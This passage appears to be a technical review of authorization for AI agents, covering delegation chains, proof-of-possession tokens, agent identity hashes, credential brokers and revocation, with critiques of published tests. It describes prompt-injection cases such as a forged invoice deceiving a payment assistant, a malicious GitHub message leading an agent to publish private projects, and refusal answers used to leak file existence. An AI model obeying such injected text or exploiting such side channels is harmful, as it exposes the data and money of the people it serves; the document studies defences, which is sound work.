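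The user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a token with a budget of 5,000 dollars. The user's private key signs it, and it allows Atlas to delegate parts of the job. Atlas grants an agent called Skyway the right to search for flights and hold seats, with a budget of 1,500 dollars. Other agents receive grants for hotels, restaurants and local transport. The grants from the user through Atlas to Skyway form a delegation chain. When Skyway asks an airline to hold two seats, the airline has to check each link:

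| Link | What the airline checks |
|---|---|
| User to Atlas | The user's signature is valid under a public key that the airline has on record. The grant names Atlas, allows it to delegate, and is still in force. |
| Atlas to Skyway | Atlas's signature is valid. The grant names Skyway, refers back to the user's grant, and is still in force. None of its limits is looser than the user's, so 1,500 dollars passes and 6,000 would not. |
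| Skyway to the airline | Skyway signs a random string from the airline, which proves that it controls the key of the agent named in the grant. The seats and their price fit Skyway's grant. |

So far, no agent can pay for anything. If a misleading web page fools Skyway during the search, Skyway can hold the wrong seats but can't buy them. Once all the agents have their holds, Atlas shows the user the whole plan. If the user approves, Atlas cancels the holding tokens and issues new ones that allow payment, with more precise amounts. The permission to pay has to come from the user, because nobody can derive a right to pay from a right to hold. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, also requires an agent that needs broader authority to get a new grant from someone entitled to give it.

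The checks reveal private information. To confirm that 1,500 dollars is less than 5,000, the airline has to learn that the customer has 5,000 dollars to spend. Subramanian and Sengupta want to keep services from learning a user's wider plans, which could influence the price or the offer. They suggest credentials that can prove one fact, such as a sufficient budget, while hiding the rest. Their message flow applies this to the user's credentials but doesn't show how the airline would compare two grants without seeing both amounts.

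The airline also sees only one branch of the trip. Atlas could grant 4,000 dollars to Skyway and 4,000 to the hotel agent. Both grants would pass because narrowing doesn't keep a running total, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out.

### When is one grant narrower than another?

In AGENTCAP, a system that checks each tool call an agent makes, Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, define narrowing with five conditions. If the parent token allows action a on resource r, for up to b calls, until time e, with d further delegations, then a child token with the values a′, r′, b′, e′ and d′ is valid only if

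a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Because d falls at every step, no chain can go on forever. To verify a chain, the system works back from the last token to the root. At each step, it checks the signature, compares the token with its parent, and confirms that nobody has revoked it.

If each child token grants no more than its parent, the last token in the chain can't grant more than the first. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, and stresses that the proof assumes the token contains the actual limits, not just a label such as "travel", and that the service can evaluate them.

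A computer can check Suresh and Gao's five conditions without knowing anything about the job, but they are too strict for the travel example. Atlas has a grant for a trip and wants to pass on a grant for flights, which is a different resource, so the user would have to give Atlas a separate flight grant from the start. *DelegateGuard* (2026) is more flexible because it lets a child agent have a subset of the parent's purposes, types of data, operations and destinations. For example, an agent that may summarize confidential contracts for the user and internal recipients can create a formatting agent that sends text only to the user. The system refuses any attempt to add an outside web address as a destination.

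Someone still has to decide what counts as a subset. In an easy case from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, reading customer case 123 is narrower than reading all support records. A program can't establish this by comparing the two phrases as text, because neither phrase states that case 123 is a support record. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that each field needs its own ordering of permissions, and Subramanian and Sengupta say the same in a footnote. In the travel example, the airline can compare two dollar amounts, but it is harder to decide whether a trip to Paris includes a flight to Brussels, since many travelers finish the journey by train.

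Macaroons avoid part of this problem. The helper's macaroon contains all the assistant's restrictions plus one more, so the payment company doesn't have to decide whether it is narrower than the assistant's. It only has to decide whether a particular payment satisfies each restriction. Biscuit's checks work the same way. The comparison is needed when each agent writes a complete new grant, as Atlas does for Skyway. But even with a macaroon, an airline has to decide whether the Brussels flight satisfies the restriction "for the Paris trip".

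### Testing the Agent Identity Protocol

The travel proposal includes no measurements. Prakash (2026) built and tested a similar system, the Agent Identity Protocol, described in *AIP*. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Prakash cites a 2025 Knostic scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

The protocol has two kinds of token. Compact tokens are for agents that call a tool directly. They are 356 bytes long and use the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, a standard way of writing signed statements. Chained tokens are for delegation and use the Biscuit format. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes and must include a note explaining its purpose. In one example, a coordinating agent starts with every tool and a budget of 5 dollars. It grants a research agent the search and browsing tools and 50 cents, and the research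 agent grants a temporary agent the search tool and 10 cents. At the end, the temporary agent can add a signed report of its result and its cost, which is 3 cents in this example. The signature shows which agent made the report but not whether the report is true.

Prakash tried six attacks on the system, 100 times each:

- calling the email tool with a token for the search tool
- delegating more often than the token allows
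- using an expired token
- checking a token against the wrong key
- leaving the purpose of a delegation blank
- altering a character in the token

The protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary JWTs, which have no rules about depth or purpose, stopped four of the six types of attack, and a setup without signatures stopped none. The 600 attempts amount to little more than six tests, because the code will usually make the same decision each time it receives the same kind of bad token. The comparison also favors the new protocol, since two of the attacks break rules it introduced. The purpose rule requires only a non-blank note, so an agent could write "research" every time.

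All six attacks involve a token that is invalid or doesn't cover the request, so none involves an agent misusing a valid token within its limits, as happens when a forged invoice deceives the firm's assistant. In Prakash's threat model, tokens can't prevent such misuse. The attacks also didn't include a thief using a stolen token before it expires, someone who has stolen an agent's private key, a service that skips the checks, agents that work together to misuse their grants, or an agent that lies about its results. The protocol doesn't add up spending either. The 10 cents in the temporary agent's token is a ceiling for that token, and the software that runs the agents has to track what they spend.

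The tokens added little delay in Prakash's test, in which one agent delegated a task to another and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchange took 2,749 milliseconds on average. Creating, delegating and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of that, or 0.086%, and the two calls to the model took almost all the rest. These are averages of ten runs on a single computer, so they leave out the time a distant service would need to fetch an agent's public key over the internet. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a comparable figure for another system, cA2A, which took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify each link in a test with 5,400 generated chains.

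These results weaken the old argument that signatures are too slow for this job. In 2014, generating one RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds on Birgisson and colleagues' server, and a signed chain needs a new pair for every delegation. Prakash's tokens use a newer signature method, Ed25519, and adding a delegation took about half a millisecond. The measurements come from different computers, but half a millisecond adds little to the second or more that an agent waits for its model.

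Suresh and Gao do test agents that receive misleading text. AGENTCAP adds provenance tracking for only the important details of a request. If the recipient of a payment appears only in an untrusted source, such as a document the agent retrieved, the system does not issue a token for the payment, even though the agent may make payments in general. Suresh and Gao ran it on two sets of prompt injection tests, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). With AGENTCAP, no attack succeeded against agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Across the models and tests, the agents' success rate at their real tasks under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the rate for unprotected agents.

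The researchers ran each test only once, and they wrote the rules for each set of tools themselves, including the rules about which sources to trust. The firm's owner would find it difficult to write such rules, because a new supplier's bank details usually arrive on the invoice, which is the kind of source the system treats as untrusted.

### A hash of the original instruction

A service at the end of a chain can check what an agent is allowed to do but not what the person at the start asked for. In *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, Yakung (2026) proposes that the issuer compute the SHA-256 hash of the person's instruction and write it into the first credential. Every credential derived from that one contains the same hash, so someone who has the original instruction can hash it again and confirm that a credential derives from that instruction.

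In Yakung's example, an inbox agent has the rights "email:read" and "email:draft", and it delegates only "email:read" to an agent that writes summaries. Unlike a macaroon's holder, the inbox agent can't delegate alone, because the issuer has to check and sign every delegation. The issuer compares the rights as text, which is easy to automate, and treats an asterisk as standing for anything, so "email:*" covers "email:read". But if the mail service later adds a right called "email:delete", every credential with "email:*" will cover that too. Birgisson and colleagues found the same problem with old macaroons.

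The hash does little to help the mail service decide whether to allow a request. The service can't recover the instruction from the hash, and even with the text it would have to judge whether reading a certain email serves the purpose. The hash also doesn't show who wrote the text. Yakung acknowledges that the protocol doesn't stop a compromised agent from using a legitimate credential, and presents the hash as a way to detect misuse afterward. To use it that way, an investigator would need an exact copy of the instruction, including spaces.

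The draft also specifies a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, to expose changes to old entries. But an entry's hash covers only the previous hash, the type of event, the credential's number and the time, and not the agent's name or rights, which the log also stores. Someone with access to the database could change "email:read" to "email:draft" in an old entry, and the check that the draft prescribes would still succeed.

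ACAP is an internet draft, a working document its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual's draft has no standing as a standard. It expires within six months unless someone updates or replaces it, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. The March 2026 version of ACAP expired on September 27. Niyikiza's draft is labeled as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's listing shows no intended status for it. Another IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, has gone further. A working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which still has to go through review before it can become a standard.

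Macaroons have no formal standard either, and Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them. An airline that wanted to accept agents' tokens today would have to choose a format without knowing which agents would support it.

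## Tying a credential to one agent and revoking it

A bearer token works for anyone who copies it, however narrow its permissions. The firm's assistant sends its mail token with every request. If the mail provider's servers write those requests to a debugging log, anyone who reads the log can use the token from another computer until it expires, and the provider's records will show only the assistant's token. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) list real leaks that no one foresaw, including Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. A dishonest service that receives an agent's token can also try it at other services. Naming the intended service in each token prevents this, but Fett and colleagues report that many organizations have found this too cumbersome.

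### Proof of possession

DPoP, also known as RFC 9449, is an extension of OAuth that makes a copied token useless without a private key. With DPoP, the assistant would read the owner's mail like this:

1. The assistant's program generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof, which is a short signed statement containing the public key, the time, a unique identifier and the address of the request.
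3. The provider checks the signature and issues an access token that includes a hash of the public key.
4. For each later request, the program signs a new proof. This one also contains a hash of the access token.
5. The mail server checks the proof's signature, address, time and token hash. It also checks that the public key in the proof matches the one in the token, and it refuses the request if any check fails.

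A thief who has only the token fails at step 5. A thief who also copies a proof can repeat a request to the same address, but only for the seconds or minutes that the server accepts that proof. The server can prevent this by remembering each proof's identifier and refusing repeats, though that is hard when many machines serve the same address without a shared record of them.

An attacker who briefly controls the agent's computer can sign proofs with future dates to use later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them elsewhere, bypassing the bank's audit controls. To stop this, the server can send an unpredictable value that the next proofs must include.

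DPoP also doesn't sign the body of a request, which usually contains a payment's amount and payee, so the encrypted connection has to protect them. Certificate-bound tokens (RFC 8705) make the proof part of setting up the connection. The agent presents a certificate and shows that it controls the matching private key, and the token contains a hash of that certificate. Fett and colleagues credit such methods with stronger protection against tampering and replay. These methods work poorly in web browsers, but that matters less for an agent that runs on a server.

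Neither method helps if an attacker controls the program that uses the key. Special hardware can stop the attacker from copying the private key, but the attacker can still ask the hardware to sign. Both methods also fail to stop a deceived assistant from paying a forged invoice.

### Who is acting for whom

A proof shows which key made a request but not on whose behalf. OAuth handles that with token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). Suppose the assistant asks a bookkeeping service to fetch an invoice from the storage service. The bookkeeping service sends the token it received to an authorization server, along with its own credentials and the address of the storage service. The authorization server checks them and issues a new token for use at the storage service. In the RFC's example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

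The new token can take one of two forms. With impersonation, it names only the owner, so the storage service's records will show the owner opening the invoice. With delegation, it also names the program that is acting for the owner, in an entry called "act". Earlier actors appear in further entries nested inside:

- subject: owner
  - act: bookkeeping service
    - act: assistant

This resembles the delegation chains of macaroons and Biscuit tokens, but the entries don't restrict access. Jones and colleagues call prior actors "informational only" and forbid services from using them in access decisions. If the assistant may read only invoices and the bookkeeping service may read everything, the assistant's name in the token doesn't keep the bookkeeping service out of the payroll folder. The authorization server can issue narrower rights, but whether it does depends on its own policy.

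An agent can also easily request more access than it needs, because a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every combination of them. An agent that needs to read mail and write files might request "read" and "write" for both services, and would then be able to write mail too.

Services also have to accept the history without verifying it, because the standard has no common rules for checking the path across several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles to fill this gap. They differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether they only declare it or also make it verifiable.

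### What counts as the same agent?

All these methods assume that a name or key refers to the same agent today as it did yesterday. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity, and an agent can stay the same at one level while changing at another:

| Level | For the firm's assistant | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained AI model | retraining |
| Agent | the model with its instructions and tools | a new instruction or tool |
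| Workload | one running copy on one server | a restart |
| Delegated | the owner's grant | expiry or a new grant |

SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, can distinguish thousands of copies of one configuration. When a process requests a certificate, SPIFFE checks the process's properties and then issues it a short-lived certificate of its own.

Such a certificate remains valid even when the agent gains a tool. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that later installs a web browser. Zhou proposes a certificate that stops working after such a change. It names the model and its version, and it includes a hash of the agent's tools. If tool i has the name nᵢ, version vᵢ, code hash hᵢ and permissions pᵢ, the issuer puts the k tools in a standard order and computes

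H = SHA-256((n₁, v₁, h₁, p₁), …, (nₖ, vₖ, hₖ, pₖ))

Before granting access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if it differs from the original. The hash doesn't cover conversations, memories or user instructions, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

Zhou tested the system on five cooperating agents that used Claude models. It detected all seven attacks, which included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code and tampering with the log, while OAuth alone detected none. OAuth was not designed to detect most of these changes, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 3.3%. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a job that took a minute.

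The hash can't prove that the model named in the certificate produced a given answer. Zhou proposes rerunning some requests and comparing the results. With randomness set to its minimum, two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the same prompt matched in 98.7% of their characters on average. Answers from Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9%, not far above the 11.4% for answers from different models. So a rerun is good evidence for some models and almost none for others. Rerunning caught one of the seven attacks that the certificate checks missed, in which an agent with a correct certificate secretly returned an attacker's text.

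The tool hash also has gaps. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the name, version and interface description, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. This is a serious weakness for agents that call tools on other companies' servers. The verifier also needs an accurate list of the current tools, and an attacker who controls the program that compiles the list can omit a tool. Prompt injection doesn't change the tools, so it leaves the hash unchanged. Zhou's log can help investigators trace an injection afterward, but the system doesn't prevent it.

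Frequent updates are another problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. With daily updates it would be 3,650. The operations take very little computing, but Zhou's rule also requires a person or organization to reauthorize every change, and ten approvals a day would soon become routine. Zhou suggests certificates that accept a range of versions, such as any release of version 2 of a search tool, which saves work by letting new code run without a new approval.

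### The overlap of three sets of rights

Even an unchanged agent may have rights that the person using it lacks. In the firm's access matrix, the assistant can pay from the company account but the bookkeeper can only view it. If the assistant takes instructions from both the owner and the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper could use it to make payments.

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system at Microsoft that prevents this. For each request, it computes

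effective access = U ∩ A ∩ C

where U is the set of rights of the person who gave the task, A is the agent's own set, and C is the set that the current circumstances allow. When the bookkeeper asks for a payment, "pay" is in A but not in U, so the system refuses. When the owner asks, "pay" is in both, and C might limit it to 500 euros and to invoices that are still open. The owner can also add payees, but the assistant can't do so even for the owner, because that right isn't in A.

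Microsoft uses the system for agents that help run its cloud network. There, C might allow an action only during an active incident and on at most ten devices. Over eight months with more than 20 agents, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorized writes. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

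The absence of unauthorized writes is less impressive than it sounds because Microsoft doesn't let the agents change core systems or network devices directly. The agents have to hand such changes to fixed workflows that people have reviewed. A harmful change that the rules permit also wouldn't count as unauthorized. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the person behind a task must have an active session, which makes it awkward to handle incidents at night. They also acknowledge that their rules don't fully cover one agent acting on another's output.

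### Revocation and token lifetimes

If someone copies the assistant's token and the owner finds out, how quickly the token stops working depends on how services check it. A service that verifies tokens offline checks only the signature and contents, so it can't detect the theft. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation in this case extremely hard or even impossible. Services can instead check each token's status with an online validation service, but this delays every request and creates a point of failure. If the validation service goes down, the other services must either reject every agent or accept tokens that may have been revoked.

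Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases, and they outline three designs that avoid relying on one central service:

- Each token refers to its parent, and the service checks every link back to the user. Revoking one grant then cuts off everything below it, but longer chains take longer to check. If each lookup takes 50 milliseconds, four links take 200.
- The issuer publishes a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents all valid tokens, and each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set. Removing a token changes the value, so that token's proof fails. Services still have to fetch the latest value, and the cryptography is complex to manage.
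- Tokens last about five minutes, and the agent has to renew them. To revoke access, the issuer refuses the next renewal.

A short lifetime limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft. The table compares two lifetimes for a stolen bearer token that services check offline:

| | Five minutes | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible misuse | 5 minutes | 90 days |
| Average misuse if the theft happens at a random moment | 2.5 minutes | 45 days |
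| Payments at one per minute, at most | 5 | 129,600 |
| Renewals per agent per year | 105,120 | about 4 |

If each payment can be up to 500 euros, the thief can take at most 2,500 euros with the short-lived token. With the long-lived token, the thief could take up to nearly 65 million euros, so the account would be empty long before the token expired.

With online checks, misuse ends when the token expires or the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. If the owner takes two days to notice that the 90-day token was stolen, the thief can use it for those two days. A policy change in Malik and colleagues' system takes effect within 30 seconds, but somebody must notice the misuse before making the change.

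Even an access token that lasts five minutes can give a program enough time to copy a mailbox. The short lifetime also only limits a thief who can't renew the token. OAuth programs often renew access with a second credential, called a refresh token, that usually lasts much longer. A thief who steals both can keep getting new access tokens until someone cancels the refresh token. DPoP can tie the refresh token to a private key as well, but an attacker who controls the agent's program can renew access just as the agent does.

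Token exchange makes revocation harder. Under the standard, exchanging a token has no effect on the old token and doesn't tightly link it to the new one. If the owner withdraws a grant after the bookkeeping service has exchanged its token, the new token may keep working until it expires. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether to pass revocations on.

### Standards in late 2026

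DPoP and token exchange are both published IETF standards, but the rules for applying them to agents are unfinished. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, and how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization. The planned project would test existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, on agents inside companies and government agencies. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a stranger's AI travel agent contacting an airline.

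The paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an announcement of a November 10 talk, still described the project as planned. NIST has also started a series of blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

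The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach their tools, relies on OAuth for authorization. According to Booth and colleagues, the protocol's specification in February followed the draft of OAuth 2.1, which was still unfinished. Otsuka and colleagues rated the protocol only a partial answer because it deliberately leaves identity out of scope.

Besides the working group's draft on agent authentication, the IETF has individual submissions on delegation. Prasad and colleagues' draft expires on December 17 unless they update it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), also an individual submission, proposes a consistent way to use the "act" entry across organizations. Its April version was due to expire on November 1.

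More general guidance is further along. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers can issue, verify and revoke tokens securely, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

### Stolen signing keys

Secure issuance matters because every check on a signed token relies on the issuer's private key. Someone who steals the payment company's signing key can write a token for any account, with any spending limit and expiry date, and the signature will verify because the real key produced it.

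Proof of possession doesn't stop this thief, who can generate a new key pair and put the public key in the forged token. Zhou's tool hash doesn't either, because whoever writes the certificate chooses the hash. A short lifetime doesn't help, because the thief can make a new token every five minutes. The damage is smaller if the stolen key belongs to an agent in the middle of a delegation chain. A thief with the key of Atlas, the travel coordinator, could forge grants to other agents, but services that check the whole chain would reject any that exceeded the user's grant to Atlas.

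A list of canceled tokens won't include a forged one, because the issuer doesn't know it exists. An online check can catch the forgery if it looks for a record that the issuer issued the token. Otherwise the issuer has to replace its signing key, and every service has to stop accepting the old public key. Services that have stored the old public key will accept forgeries until they update it.

Replacing the key also cancels every genuine token signed with the old one. If a thousand agents hold 90-day tokens, all of them need new ones at once. Agents with five-minute tokens would have requested new ones within minutes anyway, so the issuer can replace the key quickly without much disruption.

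Zhou's design assumes that no one has compromised the issuers, and it relies on standard precautions to protect them. These include keeping signing keys in special hardware, recording certificates in public logs, and requiring several parties to issue each certificate together, so that an attacker who compromises one party can't issue certificates alone.

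## Keeping keys out of the agent's hands: brokers and split keys

Proof of possession prevents a thief from using a copied token alone, but the agent's program still needs a private key to sign with, and many services accept only plain API keys. Agents can often read these keys. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's startup file contained 12 API keys, and every program on another agent's machine could read that agent's credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that in 2025 malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent systems still have no standard practice for protecting credentials.

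A broker is a trusted program that holds a credential and uses it to perform permitted actions for an agent, which never sees the credential. Maiti's company runs one beside each agent. The agent sends its request to the broker without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The broker resembles Redell's forwarder, because the agent holds only a connection that the broker can cut at any time.

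### One payment through CapSeal

A broker that forwards everything would let the agent do whatever the key allows. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a stricter one, which they built as a prototype and published in April. It runs on the same machine as the agent and works in six stages:

1. Registration: the agent's program opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the agent can't claim to be another program.
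2. Capability request: the agent states what it wants to do, with which credential and within what limits.
3. Policy decision: the broker grants the request, refuses it or asks for further approval. If it grants the request, it gives the agent a handle, which is a reference that works only in this session.
4. Invocation: the agent sends the handle and the details of the action.
5. Execution: the broker checks the details, adds the credential and performs the action itself.
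6. Audit export: the broker produces evidence of what happened from its tamper-evident log.

Suppose the firm's assistant has a handle for submitting payments to one web address at the payment company, and it now wants to pay Northside Paper 320 euros. The broker makes these checks:

1. The session is active, and the handle belongs to it.
2. The message has a higher sequence number than the last one, a random value that the broker hasn't seen before and a recent time. A recorded copy of an old message fails here.
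3. The handle hasn't expired, nobody has revoked it, and the assistant hasn't used up its allowed number of calls.
4. The current policy allows the action.
5. The type of request, the server's name and the path match the handle.
6. The request is small enough and contains only permitted headers (the lines of extra information at the start of a web request). The assistant hasn't supplied a login header of its own.
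7. The body of the request has the required structure, such as a payee, an amount and an invoice number.

If every check succeeds, the broker inserts the API key and sends the payment. It removes any credentials from the response before passing it to the assistant, and logs the request without the key. If a check fails, the broker stops before using the key.

For the seventh check, CapSeal describes the required structure in JSON Type Definition, a simple standard language that can restrict the payee to a fixed list but can't express a limit of 500 euros. That limit would have to be set in the broker's policy or at the payment company.

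For remote logins, Jin and colleagues have the broker log in and run the command itself. They reject a design in which the broker keeps the private key and signs whatever the agent sends, because the agent could then use the key almost as freely as if it held it. Their broker allows only a named server and user and approved forms of command, and it checks the server's own key against a stored copy. Programs that expect to open their own login connections have to change.

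All these protections assume that the broker, its policy engine, its store of secrets and its log work correctly. They also assume that the operating system keeps processes apart and identifies callers correctly, and that no attacker has administrator rights or control of the kernel. Anyone with administrator rights could read keys from the broker's memory or replace the broker with another program.

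Isolation can be difficult on a developer's laptop, where the agent and everything it installs may run under one user account. Ganesan's design therefore runs the program that holds the keys outside the agent's account, and that program serves only processes it started itself. Ganesan accepts that this check is weaker on operating systems that can't reliably show which program started a process.

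### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. They used fixed prompts in three situations, each with web requests and with remote logins:

| Test | Two systems with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals an API key when asked | 100% | 0% |
| Agent reveals a login key when asked | 0% | 0% |
| Agent uses a credential outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
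| Agent completes a legitimate task | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row separates CapSeal from the others, and the design almost guarantees that result because an agent can't reveal a key it never had. The third row provides no evidence that the broker prevents misuse, since the unprotected systems had no misuse either. A useful test would need attacks that succeed against agents without a broker. The confidence interval for the third row runs from 0% to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials.

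The researchers also measured delay. They compared CapSeal with direct execution and with two other mediators, programs that check an agent's actions before carrying them out. One mediator followed the design of CaMeL, which works out the permitted flow of data from the user's request. The other followed ClawKeeper, which watches agents while they run. These are the median times over 500 trials for each system and type of request:

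| System | Web request | Remote command |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 0.160 ms | 7.470 ms |
| CapSeal | 0.309 ms | 7.678 ms |
| CaMeL-style | 0.392 ms | 7.795 ms |
| ClawKeeper-style | 0.896 ms | 8.421 ms |

CapSeal added only 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to a remote command. It was faster than the other two mediators, but the evidence for this is weak because Jin and colleagues rebuilt those two from public descriptions and left out parts such as the calls to AI models. The slowest 5% of remote commands also took at least 10.5 milliseconds with CapSeal, slightly longer than with either of the others.

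Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, which is already in use. They ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox where an agent's code runs. A request to GitHub, a service that stores software projects, succeeded even though the code had no key. They didn't find the key in the program's settings or in the usual files. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no key came back, so the vault wasn't attaching it to requests for other services.

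All 16 checks had the expected result, but one connection failed because an economic data service required its key in the web address and the vault was set to send it in a header. The failure didn't expose the key. Kenney and colleagues say their study was small and didn't examine how the vault encrypts keys, whether its log is complete, or what happens if a connected service is compromised.

### Misuse through the broker

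CapSeal's checks can all pass even when a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name has deceived the assistant, as can happen with signed tokens. Kenney and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, before and after adding a vault, and multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. In their judgment, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for excessive permissions from 20 to 15.

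Excessive permissions caused one of the incidents Ganesan lists. In 2025, a malicious message in a public GitHub project led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every project its user could access. A broker holding the same token would have made the same requests unless its rules kept the private projects separate.

The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) limits this damage by issuing a new, narrower token each time one agent delegates to another. It ties each token to the agent that receives it and checks every tool call, so an attacker who takes over an agent gets only that agent's narrower permissions. The damage depends on how well those permissions were chosen.

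### What a refusal can reveal

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose an email persuades the assistant to look for a file called "layoffs-march" in the payroll folder. If the broker answers "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the assistant can tell the sender that the file exists without having read it. Chinaei (2026) names this kind of leak in *Causality Laundering* and points out that systems that track data miss it because no protected data has moved. Each answer reveals only a yes or no, but ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 combinations, enough to start working out which files a company keeps.

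The simplest remedy is to give the same answer for every refusal. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend this for credential wallets, which are brokers that hold a person's credentials and prove facts from them to other services. If the broker also gives that answer for files that don't exist, the assistant can't tell a protected file from a missing one. It also can't tell whether it has mistyped the name, so it may waste time on a request that will never succeed.

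Wallets can also leak information through successful answers, because a service that learns one harmless fact at a time may end up with a profile of the user. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest limiting the number of requests or asking the user to approve each disclosure. They also want the wallet to send its proof straight to the service and tell the agent only whether the service accepted it. They recommend using HMAC with a secret key instead of a plain hash, because anyone can hash every possible birth date and look for a match, but can't do so with HMAC unless they have the key.

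Chinaei's remedy is a program that records each refusal and treats the agent's next action as possibly influenced by it. In the example, the program would block the reply to the sender. Chinaei tested it on three hand-made attacks, one of which used a refusal. The program stopped all three, taking less than a millisecond per decision, while a simpler tracker stopped none.

The method will also block harmless actions. If the assistant requests the wrong folder and then tries to pay a genuine invoice, the method may block the payment because it followed that request. Chinaei acknowledges this and adds that the method can miss leaks that take several steps. The test covered only three scenarios and involved no AI model, so it can't show how often either error would occur in ordinary work.

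### The broker as a target

A broker that serves many agents collects their keys in one place. OpenCode Console, for example, lets members of a team use AI models without seeing the team's keys. On October 16, 2026, an intruder reached one of OpenCode's older systems and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console's users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode told those users to revoke their keys with the AI providers. A provider would still accept a copy of a key that had only been deleted from Console.

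Console's spending limits couldn't cap the use of a copied key either, since Console counts only the requests that pass through it. One user reported unauthorized charges of $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. OpenCode has not said that anyone copied or used the keys. A limit set with the provider applies wherever the request comes from, and using a separate key for each tool makes it easier to tell which key leaked.

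Some brokers also see everything the agent reads and writes. Many agents reach AI models through a router, a service that chooses a provider, adds that provider's key and passes the messages along. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a dishonest router can copy secrets from the messages or change the model's answer before the agent acts on it. Their router, AEGIS, handles messages inside a hardware enclave, a part of the processor's memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. Before sending a message, the agent's computer checks a hardware-signed statement containing a hash of the program in the enclave.

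AEGIS blocked four kinds of attack that all worked against an ordinary router, and added about six milliseconds per request. The program that handles the messages is 851 lines long, short enough that other people can realistically inspect it. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and leaks through the processor's side effects. AEGIS leaves the providers' keys outside the enclave, on the operator's ordinary computer. An intruder there couldn't read the messages but could copy the keys, and keys were what OpenCode's users stood to lose. Jin and colleagues propose running CapSeal's broker in an enclave, but their prototype doesn't do this.

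Ganesan proposes replacing copyable keys with private keys that never leave the secure hardware that creates them. Each agent would have a separate key for each service. The program that runs the agent would identify the service from the live connection, so a deceived model couldn't get a signature for one service and use it at another. Ganesan hasn't yet built the full system, which would fall back on an ordinary broker for services that accept only older kinds of token.

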